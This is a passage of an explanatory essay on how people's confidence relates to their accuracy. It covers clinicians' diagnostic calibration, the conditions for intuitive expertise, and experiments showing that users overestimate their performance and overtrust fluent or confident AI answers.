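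Years in practice made little difference to diagnostic accuracy in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial skin lesions. On the hardest set of diagnoses, clinicians with less than a year's experience were right 47.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for those with more than eight years. Confidence was a somewhat better guide to whether an answer was right. Answers that clinicians gave with mild or strong confidence were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% for all answers.

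Inexperienced clinicians are not always overconfident either. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, anaesthesiology residents answered 80.9% of the questions correctly but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident. The paper treats this gap as underconfidence, which overstates the case, because a resident who does not mark an answer as confident may still think it is probably right. The residents were right more often when they were confident, with 90.8% of confident answers correct compared with 63.3% of the rest. Even so, about half of the residents were confident in at least one wrong answer.

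In the largest survey of this research, *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung (2025) reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration, and concluded that clinicians' confidence was not well calibrated at any level of experience. Experienced clinicians did, however, seem better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. In one study, they were no more accurate in their first diagnosis than less experienced colleagues but were more willing to change it.

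Aiyer and colleagues propose that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and on how well a clinician gathers and interprets information, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the amount of information gathered. If they are right, a clinician who gains experience but not knowledge will become more confident but no more accurate. They base the proposal on a few studies of uneven design, whose quality they did not assess. The medical students in their review also complicate the pattern, because their calibration improved with years of education but not with tested knowledge.

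### Regular environments and clear feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman built a career on showing how intuitive judgement fails, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders whose intuition works well. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to explore their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, skilled intuition develops only under two conditions:

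- **A regular environment.** The situation must offer cues that have a stable relationship to what happens next.
- **An opportunity to learn the cues.** The person needs long practice, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could recognise a dangerous infection before the baby's blood test came back positive, using signs that they could not at first describe. Those signs did predict infection, and a nurse who suspected one soon found out whether the baby had it. Share prices do not meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Long-range political forecasting does not meet it either, and the highly educated experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for years forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

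A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, sorted occupations by whether expertise had developed in them. It had among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, among others, but not among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists or court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for being expert at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think it is normal. For example, an auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable but poor at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People have difficulty seeing where their own expertise ends, so they carry confidence earned on one task over to another.

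The conditions explain accuracy more directly than they explain calibration. Slovic's handicappers picked few winners, but when they had five variables they were nearly calibrated because they expected to pick few. In principle, a person in an unpredictable environment can be perfectly calibrated by staying unsure. A regular environment makes it possible to be right, but calibration depends on feedback that lets people discover how often they are right.

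Rain forecasters get unusually good feedback. They state a probability and find out the next day whether it rained, whatever they predicted. They can then look back at all the days they gave a 90% chance of rain and count how many were wet. Doctors seldom state a probability, so even a doctor who learns that a diagnosis was wrong may not be able to tell whether "fairly sure" was too strong. Doctors also don't learn every outcome, and which ones they learn depends partly on what they suspected.

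Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that someone who knows the outcomes of all earlier events when making each new estimate should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent of one another, which is a strong condition. The result concerns what a consistent reasoner should expect, so it doesn't prove that real people with good feedback will become calibrated.

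Feedback does not always correct overconfidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. This may be because the statistics covered the assessments as a group and did too little to show what was wrong with any one of them.

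### How a diagnostician can gain confidence from practice alone

Suppose a diagnostician is right in 80% of cases and never improves. Patients who got the right diagnosis recover or go home. Of those who got the wrong one, one in ten comes back or otherwise reveals the mistake, and the others get better anyway, see another doctor, or die of what seems to be the expected disease. If the diagnostician counts every case without bad news as a success, the apparent success rate is

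apparent success = 1 − *r*(1 − *a*),

where *a* is true accuracy and *r* is the share of mistakes that come to light. With *a* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, it is 98%.

Assume the diagnostician starts with an accurate belief of 80%, held as firmly as if it came from ten earlier cases, eight right and two wrong. After *n* new cases, averaging the old and new experience gives a believed accuracy of

(8 + 0.98*n*) / (10 + *n*).

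| New cases | True accuracy | Belief if every mistake comes to light | Belief if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 490 | 80% | 80% | 98% |

The diagnostician in the last column is confident because they learned from a misleading record, not because they are vain or careless. The same gap in the record also helps explain why accuracy stays flat, because someone who doesn't know which cases went wrong cannot work out what those cases had in common.

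The calculation depends on diagnosticians assuming they were right whenever they hear nothing back. Aiyer and colleagues note that clinicians who lack clear feedback may carry on as if it had been positive. A diagnostician who knew that only one mistake in ten comes to light could correct for this by multiplying the known mistakes by ten, but few doctors could know the right multiplier, since finding it would require looking for mistakes that nobody had noticed.

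An autopsy is one way to check a diagnosis. In *Final Cut*, an essay on the decline of the autopsy, Gawande (2001) describes how awkward it is for a doctor to ask a grieving family for permission. Doctors who feel sure of the cause of death have little reason to ask. In Podbregar and colleagues' intensive care unit, autopsies were more common when the diagnosis had been uncertain, so doctors were more likely to have a diagnosis checked if they already doubted it. The table of errors suggests that the diagnoses they were certain of needed checking almost as much.

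Doctors get similarly uneven feedback on skin lesions. When Helm and colleagues' participants judged photographs of ten melanomas, they gave a wrong diagnosis and recommended doing nothing in 12.1% of their responses. In a clinic, a doctor who removes a suspicious mole gets a laboratory report on it, but one who leaves it alone gets no report and would learn of a mistake only if the patient came back.

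Feedback can also be worse than no feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had strong intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the people he suspected, and the outcomes he saw all seemed to confirm his skill. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments "wicked" because people learn the wrong lessons from experience in them.

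### Unequal feedback from an AI tool

People who use an AI tool every day get uneven feedback, since they can usually see when a prompt has failed but often don't find out about the errors they miss. They can reword a failed prompt and see within seconds whether the next answer is better, so they have a good chance of learning any patterns in how the tool responds to instructions.

Users learn much less from hidden errors. Someone who approves a report with a wrong figure may find out only months later, or a client may notice and say nothing. Even when the error is found, the user may have moved on to other work and forgotten how sure they felt.

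A rough calculation suggests that users might learn little about hidden errors from daily use. Suppose that 2% of an agent's outputs contain a hidden error and that the user ever finds out about one in ten of these errors. The user then learns of one error in every 500 outputs, or about one every five working weeks at 20 outputs a day. The same user might see several failed prompts a day. With a more reliable agent, the user would learn of hidden errors even less often.

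Practice with AI tools should therefore raise confidence and elicitation skill together but improve verification skill much less. This is an example of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They describe financial analysts who judge a company's commercial prospects well and wrongly assume that they can also tell whether its shares are cheap. Similarly, someone who has become good at getting usable work from an agent may treat that success as evidence that they can tell whether the work is correct. Colleagues choosing a reviewer may make the same mistake, since Kahneman and Klein note that observers also have trouble seeing where an expert's skill ends.

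AI tools may also not be regular enough, because developers often replace the models behind them. Shanteau found that expertise develops more easily when the material people judge stays the same. A user who has learned that an older model invents references may keep checking references after a newer model has mostly stopped inventing them, and miss the different errors it makes.

There are good reasons to doubt the argument. Heavy users see obvious failures more often than anyone else, which might make them more suspicious of all AI output, even output that looks fine. Some users also learn of hidden errors from automated tests, audits or customers, and people with domain knowledge can find errors themselves by checking details against what they know. Riedl and Weidmann's results also suggest that people who work well with AI may be good at noticing mistakes.

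Studies of AI users can test this argument. If it is right, practised users should be more confident than beginners when both review the same work, and they should catch more errors, but mainly of the kinds that practice has revealed to them. If they also caught more errors of kinds that rarely come to light in ordinary use, practice would be teaching verification in some way the argument doesn't cover. If they were no more confident than beginners, the argument would be wrong about confidence. Later experiments with ChatGPT users, programmers and doctors measured different parts of this, and the researchers knew the AI's errors in advance.

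## ChatGPT users who overestimated their scores on law school logic questions

Fernandes and colleagues ran two experiments on how well ChatGPT users judge their own results. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the work in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the Aalto University press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the psychologist Robin Welsch summed up one result as "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the figures in the preprint support a narrower conclusion.

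### Study 1: 20 questions with ChatGPT

In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which required no knowledge of law. Each question appeared next to a chat window running GPT-4o. Participants had to send at least one prompt per question and could copy the whole question with a button. After each answer, they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", scored from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

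The ChatGPT users got 12.98 questions right on average but estimated 16.50, about 3.5 too many. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so participants did slightly worse than if they had copied its answers. Fernandes and colleagues count 55% of participants as having beaten ChatGPT, but that includes 59 people who scored 14, barely above its average. Nobody scored more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than any participant's actual score.

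Participants seem to have overestimated their scores largely because they overrated ChatGPT. They guessed afterwards that it would have got about 17.7 questions right on its own, four more than it did. They thought they would have got 11.6 right without it, the same figure they had given before they started, so there is no sign that using ChatGPT made them think they were better at logic. Before seeing it answer any of the questions, they expected to get 16.0 right with its help, and working through the test raised that estimate by only half a question.

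The confidence ratings for individual answers were not much help in finding mistakes. Mean confidence was 82.5 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones, and the mean AUC was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, someone with 13 right answers and seven wrong ones who rechecked the seven answers they felt least sure of would find 3.2 mistakes on average. Rechecking seven answers at random would find 2.5. For 36 participants, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

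When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Another 22% said they had used it to check their own answers. According to Aalto University, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and Welsch suggests that more prompting might give people better feedback on their performance. The preprint reports 11,944 prompts for 4,920 answers, an average of 2.4 per answer, so some people must have sent several. Neither experiment varied the number of prompts, so they can't show whether longer exchanges improve calibration or only raise confidence.

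### Study 2: the same test with and without ChatGPT

Study 1 had no group working without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared its results with earlier data from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* reported results from 3,543 people who answered the same questions without any help. On average, they scored 9.45 and estimated 10.86, an overestimate of 1.4 questions. ChatGPT users overestimated by more than twice as much. But Jansen and colleagues had recruited from a different website, so the two samples may have differed in more than their use of AI.

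Study 2 provides a better comparison. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 people from one website, split them into a group with ChatGPT and a group without AI, and promised both groups a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated right answers | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
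| Wrong answers | 6.69 | 10.29 |
| Wrong answers implied by the estimate | 2.87 | 6.38 |
| Mean AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 questions higher than people without it and estimated their scores 3.5 higher, so both groups overestimated by almost the same amount. Confidence ratings for individual answers suggest less overconfidence with AI. Mean confidence was about 18 points above accuracy with ChatGPT and about 27 points above it without, though this comparison treats the slider ratings as percentages, and the slider was not labeled that way. ChatGPT users were about as good as the others at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

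The same overestimate can matter more when fewer errors remain. People without AI expected 62% as many wrong answers as they had, while ChatGPT users expected only 43% as many. Someone who decides how much checking work needs by guessing how many errors remain would underestimate them by a larger proportion with ChatGPT.

The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly, which may have made the groups less alike. The preprint's figures for the group without AI are also slightly inconsistent, since the subgroup averages imply a score of about 9.5, which would make the overestimate 4.1. Neither problem is evidence that ChatGPT increased overestimation.

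### Does AI literacy bring overconfidence?

The headline about AI literacy is based on the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL), a questionnaire that the ChatGPT users completed at the end. Laupichler, Aster and colleagues designed it for people without formal education in AI or computer science, as described in *Development of the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy"* (2023). It has 31 statements about what a person knows or can do, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

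Laupichler, Aster and colleagues (2024) describe the AI literacy scale's three subscales in *Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI*. Technical understanding has 14 items, on subjects such as basic machine learning methods. Critical appraisal has ten, on subjects such as data privacy and the weaknesses of AI. Practical application has seven, on AI in daily life and examples of its uses. Practical application is the closest of the three to elicitation skill, but it isn't very close. Someone who has never written a prompt could agree with one of its statements, that they can give examples from daily life of where they might encounter AI.

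The table shows how each subscale correlated with overestimation, mean confidence and sensitivity. The first figure in each cell is from Study 1 and the second is from Study 2. An asterisk marks correlations that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Self-rated subscale | Overestimation | Mean confidence | Sensitivity (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21\*, 0.20\* | 0.13\*, 0.21\* | −0.10, −0.21\* |
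| Critical appraisal | 0.10, 0.14\* | 0.25\*, 0.14\* | 0.03, −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.24\*, 0.22\* | 0.05, −0.15\* |

Only self-rated technical understanding of AI correlated with overestimation in both studies. The correlation of 0.2 is small, accounting for about 4% of the differences in how much people overestimated. People who thought they knew little about AI were overconfident too. In Study 1, someone one standard deviation below average in technical understanding would have overestimated by about 2.7 questions, compared with about 4.3 for someone one standard deviation above.

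In the two studies combined, practical application has a correlation with overestimation of about 0.07 (95% interval roughly −0.02 to 0.16), which is consistent with a weak relationship or none, but not a strong one. This correlation also differs from the one for technical understanding by more than chance would easily explain. A standard test for comparing two such correlations gives *t* values of about 2.7 and 2.5. "AI literacy" in the headline therefore mostly means how well people think they understand the technology. Welsch similarly says in the press release that AI literacy may be very technical and not much help in working with AI.

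The results for practical application still give the overconfidence claim some support. In both studies, people who rated themselves higher on this skill were more confident in their answers but did not score reliably higher (correlations of 0.06 and 0.12). In Study 2, their confidence was also slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. That result is weak, because the correlation in Study 1 was close to zero and the researchers tested many correlations.

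None of these correlations shows that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Both the literacy score and the estimated test score are self-ratings, so a person who tends to rate themselves highly would score high on both. This tendency would have the most room to raise ratings of technical understanding, which averaged 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.0 on the other two subscales. Self-ratings can be very generous. Laupichler and colleagues excluded seven people from their study of medical students for agreeing, at least in part, that they were among the world's top ten AI researchers.

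Fernandes and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to the people who worked without AI, so they could not check whether people who rated their technical understanding highly would have overestimated their scores just as much on a logic test without AI. If so, the correlation would reflect general self-confidence and have little to do with using ChatGPT.

Self-rated literacy also seems to predict tested literacy poorly, as Verí's pooled estimate suggested, and it may predict behaviour no better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a trial of AI literacy teaching, students' ratings of their own AI knowledge did not predict how they managed their use of a chatbot or how well they did the task.

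### The Dunning–Kruger effect and the dispute about its cause

Fernandes and colleagues also asked whether ChatGPT changes who overestimates most. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do worst on a task overestimate themselves the most. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported it in 1999 after testing students at Cornell University. On a logical reasoning test, students in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th on average. Those in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low.

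Kruger and Dunning argued that people need much the same skills to get an answer right as to recognise that an answer is right. People without those skills do badly and can't tell that they have.

But the same pattern can appear when nobody has any insight into their own performance. Suppose everyone who takes a 20-question test estimates that they got 14 right, whatever their real score. Someone who got 8 overestimates by six and someone who got 18 underestimates by four, so the low scorer looks less self-aware even though both made the same guess.

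McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, defend a milder version of this explanation, in which people are unsure of their scores and their estimates drift towards a fairly optimistic middle value. They gave 151 students and graduates picture puzzles, and measured skill on one set and overestimation on another, so that luck on a single test could not create a false link between the two. Less skilled people overestimated their scores more, though they were less confident than skilled people. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but no worse than their limited information about the puzzles would predict. In the researchers' statistical model, differences in scores produced the greater overestimation among less skilled people, and differences in self-insight slightly reduced it.

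Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, attribute the effect instead to the limits of the scale. A student who usually scores 97 out of 100 can predict at most 3 points too high but up to 97 points too low, and the reverse is true near zero. They built this into a model of exam predictions by 665 students in Moscow and report a near-perfect fit. However, that fit required them to assume prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, when the standard deviation of the students' actual errors was about 13. The limits of the scale probably explain only part of the effect.

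Jansen and colleagues come closer to supporting Kruger and Dunning. They compared two models of how a rational person would estimate a score from prior beliefs and a sense of which answers were right. In one, everyone was equally good at judging whether an answer was right. In the other, which fitted the data better, low scorers were worse at it. In the best version of this second model, the lowest scorers on the logic questions misjudged their answers 50% of the time, no better than chance, and even the highest scorers misjudged theirs 35% of the time.

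McIntosh et al. and Jansen et al. both found that low scorers are worse at telling which of their answers are right, but they disagree about whether this is why low scorers overestimate their scores. The shared finding matters more for choosing a reviewer, because a reviewer has to identify particular wrong answers, not guess a total score.

### Why the effect seemed to disappear with ChatGPT

Fernandes and colleagues tested for the effect with a model that gives each person a skill level, θ. The chance of a right answer is Φ(θ), where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a proportion. The person's belief about that chance is

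believed chance = Φ((θ + *b*) / σ).

Here *b* is a bias shared by the whole group. If σ is 1, estimates rise as much as skill does. If σ is above 1, estimates vary less between people than skill does, so if the bias is optimistic, low scorers overestimate more than high scorers. The researchers take this as the sign of a Dunning–Kruger effect.

In Study 1, σ was 1.78 for the people Jansen and colleagues tested without AI and 1.01 for the ChatGPT users. In Study 2, it was 1.53 without AI (95% interval 1.18 to 1.96) and 1.13 with ChatGPT (0.93 to 1.36). Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears when people use AI.

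The simple averages show less of a change. In Study 1, the 110 lowest-scoring ChatGPT users still overestimated their scores by 4.5 questions (10.8 right, 15.3 estimated), compared with 1.7 for the 22 highest-scoring (16 right, 17.7 estimated). ChatGPT also made people's scores more alike. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, which left few differences in skill for their estimates to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how they had done, without removing the underlying effect.

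In both studies, the best performers overestimated their scores less than the worst performers did. The press release nevertheless describes a "reversal" of the effect, because people who considered themselves more AI literate overestimated more. Those people did not score higher, however, and a reversal would require the best performers to overestimate the most.

### The theory of metacognitive decoupling

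In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research up to March 2026, Koch (2026) argues against the popular idea that AI simply strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect. Koch instead proposes a theory of "metacognitive decoupling" (metacognition is people's ability to monitor their own thinking). The theory concerns the quality of the output, how well the user understands it, how able the user feels, and how well calibrated the user is.

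Without AI, the quality of someone's work usually reflects their understanding, so a novice's essay reads as if a novice wrote it. With AI, a novice can hand in work that looks like an expert's without understanding it much better than before. According to Koch, users then judge themselves by the work, so they rate themselves higher as its quality rises, while their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

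Fernandes and colleagues did not measure understanding. Koch relies on a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, with nearly a thousand students, for that part of the theory. Students who practised mathematics with a basic GPT-4 tool did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on a later test without it.

Study 2 fits the idea that self-assessment follows output, since ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by almost the same amount. Koch describes a gap between self-assessment and performance that widens with AI, which holds for Study 1 and its borrowed comparison group but not for Study 2. Participants in Study 1 also gave the same estimate of their unaided ability before and after the test, so they do not seem to have mistaken ChatGPT's work for their own understanding. The theory is also hard to refute on calibration, because it allows calibration either to fall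 or to stay the same.

Koch predicts that decoupling should be weaker in people who have some independent sign of how well they are doing, such as domain knowledge or outside feedback, and stronger in people who rely on fluent output. If so, elicitation skill alone would do little to protect a user, because it improves the output without providing an independent way to check it.

### What would change with a better model

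These experiments used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and the amount of overestimation depends heavily on how good the model is. Suppose people copy the answers of a newer model that gets 19 of the 20 questions right. If they still estimate their score at 17.1, as the ChatGPT users in Study 2 did, they will underestimate it by about two questions.

The correlation with technical understanding could also reverse. People who rated their understanding highly gave higher estimates of their scores without scoring any higher. If the model were nearly always right, their estimates would be closer to their actual scores, and they would appear better calibrated than everyone else.

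A better model would not by itself help users tell which answer was wrong. If the model got 19 of 20 answers right and users' AUC stayed at 0.62, they would on average be less confident in 7.2 of the right answers than in the wrong one. A user who rechecked the answers, starting with the ones they doubted most, would reach the mistake at about the eighth answer on average, compared with the tenth or eleventh in random order.

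The preprint reports people's total scores but not how often they corrected ChatGPT's wrong answers, so it gives no catch rate.

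## How people judge when the AI's answer is wrong

Two sets of experiments from 2026 allow a separate look at the questions an AI got wrong, unlike the ChatGPT users' total scores. In one, nearly all of the AI's answers were wrong. In the other, people judged thousands of safety-related questions, and the researchers knew which ones an AI model had got wrong.

### Film questions with wrong advice

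In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. Participants could leave any question blank or say they didn't know.

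In each of the five experiments, some people could see the AI's answers and others worked without AI. The first experiment used the live model, and the others used answers stored from it. The last three also tested payments, with some participants earning 10 cents for each right answer, losing 10 cents for each wrong one, and getting nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "Don't know", without AI | "Don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
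|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with payments | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with payments | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, with payments | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, because the share of right answers fell by more than half when there were no payments. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have replaced "don't know" with wrong answers and kept their right ones. In Experiment 3, about 41% of the answers people attempted without AI were right, compared with 11% with AI. Copying every stored answer would also have scored about 11%, because two of the 18 stored answers matched ones the researchers accepted.

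Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. Without payments, mean confidence was 30 out of 100 for people working alone and 76 for people with AI. If we read the ratings as percentages, people working alone were overconfident by about 2 points and people with AI by about 66. With payments, mean confidence was 38 for people working alone and 74 for people with AI.

Payments helped a little. People who stood to lose money asked for the AI's advice less often (in Experiment 2, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4; in Experiment 3, on 4.5 instead of 5.3), and they got more answers right. In Experiments 3 and 4, they also said "I don't know" more often when they had AI. But under these rules, it pays to answer only if the answer is at least 50% likely to be right. In Experiment 3, people with AI and payments answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right. At those rates, a person would lose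 about 36 cents on average over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone working alone.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payments on "don't know" answers, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold an answer, not their ability to. The confidence ratings suggest that the mistake may instead lie mainly in how sure people felt, because someone who is 74% sure of an answer is right to give it under these rules.

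The participants had reason to trust the AI. Most people have found chatbots right far more often than 11% of the time, and when the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, those models were often right on all but the hardest one. People working alone got about 28% right, so they would do better by copying any AI that was right more often than that. The experiments measure the harm from deferring to the AI when it is wrong. They don't show whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues name as an open question.

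### Advice that people requested and advice that simply appeared

People had to ask for the AI's answer in Experiments 1 to 3, but in Experiment 4 it appeared automatically beside every question. This difference is relevant to the claim about elicitation skill because people might trust an answer more if they obtained it themselves.

"Don't know" answers fell by about as much when the advice simply appeared as when people requested it. Without payments, they fell from 32% to 2% when people requested the advice and from 35% to 1% when it appeared unrequested. With payments, they fell from 41% to 8% when people requested it and from 39% to 7% when they didn't.

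The comparison is weaker than it looks because people were not randomly assigned between the two experiments. People in Experiment 3 also requested advice on 88% of the questions when there were no payments, so they saw nearly as much of it as people in Experiment 4. Neither experiment measured confidence, so requesting an answer could still make people surer of it.

Participants in these experiments requested advice by choosing an option on the screen. They did not write the question, reject a poor reply or ask for more detail. Someone who has spent ten minutes refining an answer may feel more attached to it than someone who clicked once. The experiments show that AI advice can have this effect even when people don't ask for it, but not whether putting effort into asking makes the effect stronger.

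### Why a fluent answer raises confidence

The size of the effect is surprising given earlier research on advice. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it, and advice that conflicts with a person's own view normally lowers their confidence. The researchers suggest that seeing a fluent answer makes people less demanding about how much they need to know before giving one. They did not test this against other explanations, such as general trust in AI or the lower effort of giving a ready-made answer.

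In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of an AI's answer affects people's confidence in that answer. They showed 301 people questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some were multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics, answered by the older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. Others were trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

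People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers distinguished them better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers could not get most of this information from the explanations.

A second set of experiments varied the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and how sure the AI was. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them judge which answers were right (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Different people saw the same questions with explanations of different lengths, so the questions can't account for the rise in confidence.

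Most of the participants lacked domain knowledge. When they overrode the AI on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. An expert might get more from a long explanation by checking its steps, but these experiments did not test this. The researchers chose questions on which the models were wrong between 37% and 50% of the time, so we can infer little about newer models from the amount of overconfidence they found.

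Even the shortest answers in these experiments read smoothly, so length is not a measure of fluency here. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) addresses fluency more directly, reporting that people evaluating chatbot answers recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

Relying on fluency and detail is reasonable when a person wrote the text, because people usually find it hard to write a clear, detailed explanation of something they don't understand. An invented example shows what happens when readers apply the same rule to AI. Suppose that human advisers give a fluent explanation 90% of the time when they are right and 45% of the time when they are wrong. A fluent explanation then doubles the odds that the adviser is right, so a reader who started at 70% should move to 82%:

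0.7 / 0.3 × (0.90 / 0.45) ≈ 4.7 to 1, or 82%.

Now suppose that an AI gives a fluent explanation 99% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The explanation should not change the odds that the answer is right, so a reader who moves from 70% to 82% is 12 points too confident. The reader is also no better at spotting wrong answers, because right and wrong answers get the same boost. Steyvers and colleagues found this pattern with length. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

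An AI's tone can also affect confidence. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after they stopped using a confident AI. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, found that more detail and a moderately confident tone moved people towards the AI's view, but very definitive language could discourage them from changing their minds.

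People have some sense of when an AI is wrong. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) were more confident in both the model's response and their own final answer when the model was right than when it was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found the same, but the difference averaged only about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale. A difference that small would give a reviewer very little help in deciding which answers to recheck.

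### AI explanations compared with passages from the source

An explanation does not always help people check an AI's answer, even when they are told it is meant for checking. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the statements were wrong but plausible, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada. Participants marked each statement as correct or incorrect and rated how sure they were.

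The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of help. One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the statement's wording. The third saw an explanation that a language model wrote after the researchers asked it to justify the statement.

The published averages are enough to work out the catch rate. If 30% of the statements are wrong,

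catch rate = (accuracy − share of all statements accepted + 0.3) / 0.6.

| | Whole article | Matching paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of all statements accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate for correct statements (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Confidence in own verdict, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
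| Trust in the AI's statements, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Seconds per statement | 46 | 33 | 25 |

People with AI explanations caught about half as many errors as people with matching paragraphs, but they accepted almost every correct statement, so overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. They were just as confident in their verdicts as everyone else, even though they missed far more errors.

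*d*′ (how well people told right answers from wrong ones), calculated from the group averages, was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups. The criterion (reluctance to reject), calculated the same way, was about 0.1 with matching paragraphs, 0.4 with the whole article and 1.2 with AI explanations. These figures are rough because averages can hide differences between people, but they suggest that the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's answers.

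This may be partly due to the instructions. Participants read that a different AI would check whether each statement was correct and explain why. But the researchers had asked that AI to defend every statement, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. People who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to trust it. The result applies best to users who ask a chatbot to explain its own answer and treat the explanation as a second opinion.

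The harm was greatest on complicated statements, such as summaries of an article's main finding. The kind of help did not reliably affect accuracy on simple facts, such as a location.

### Safety questions judged by 416 raters

The AI got nearly all the film questions wrong, so someone who always ignored it would have done well. Shi and colleagues used a more realistic mixture. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. These included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and whether statements about different cultures were true. For each question, they took the most common answer among three raters as the "committee's answer".

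Some raters worked alone and others had one of two kinds of AI help:

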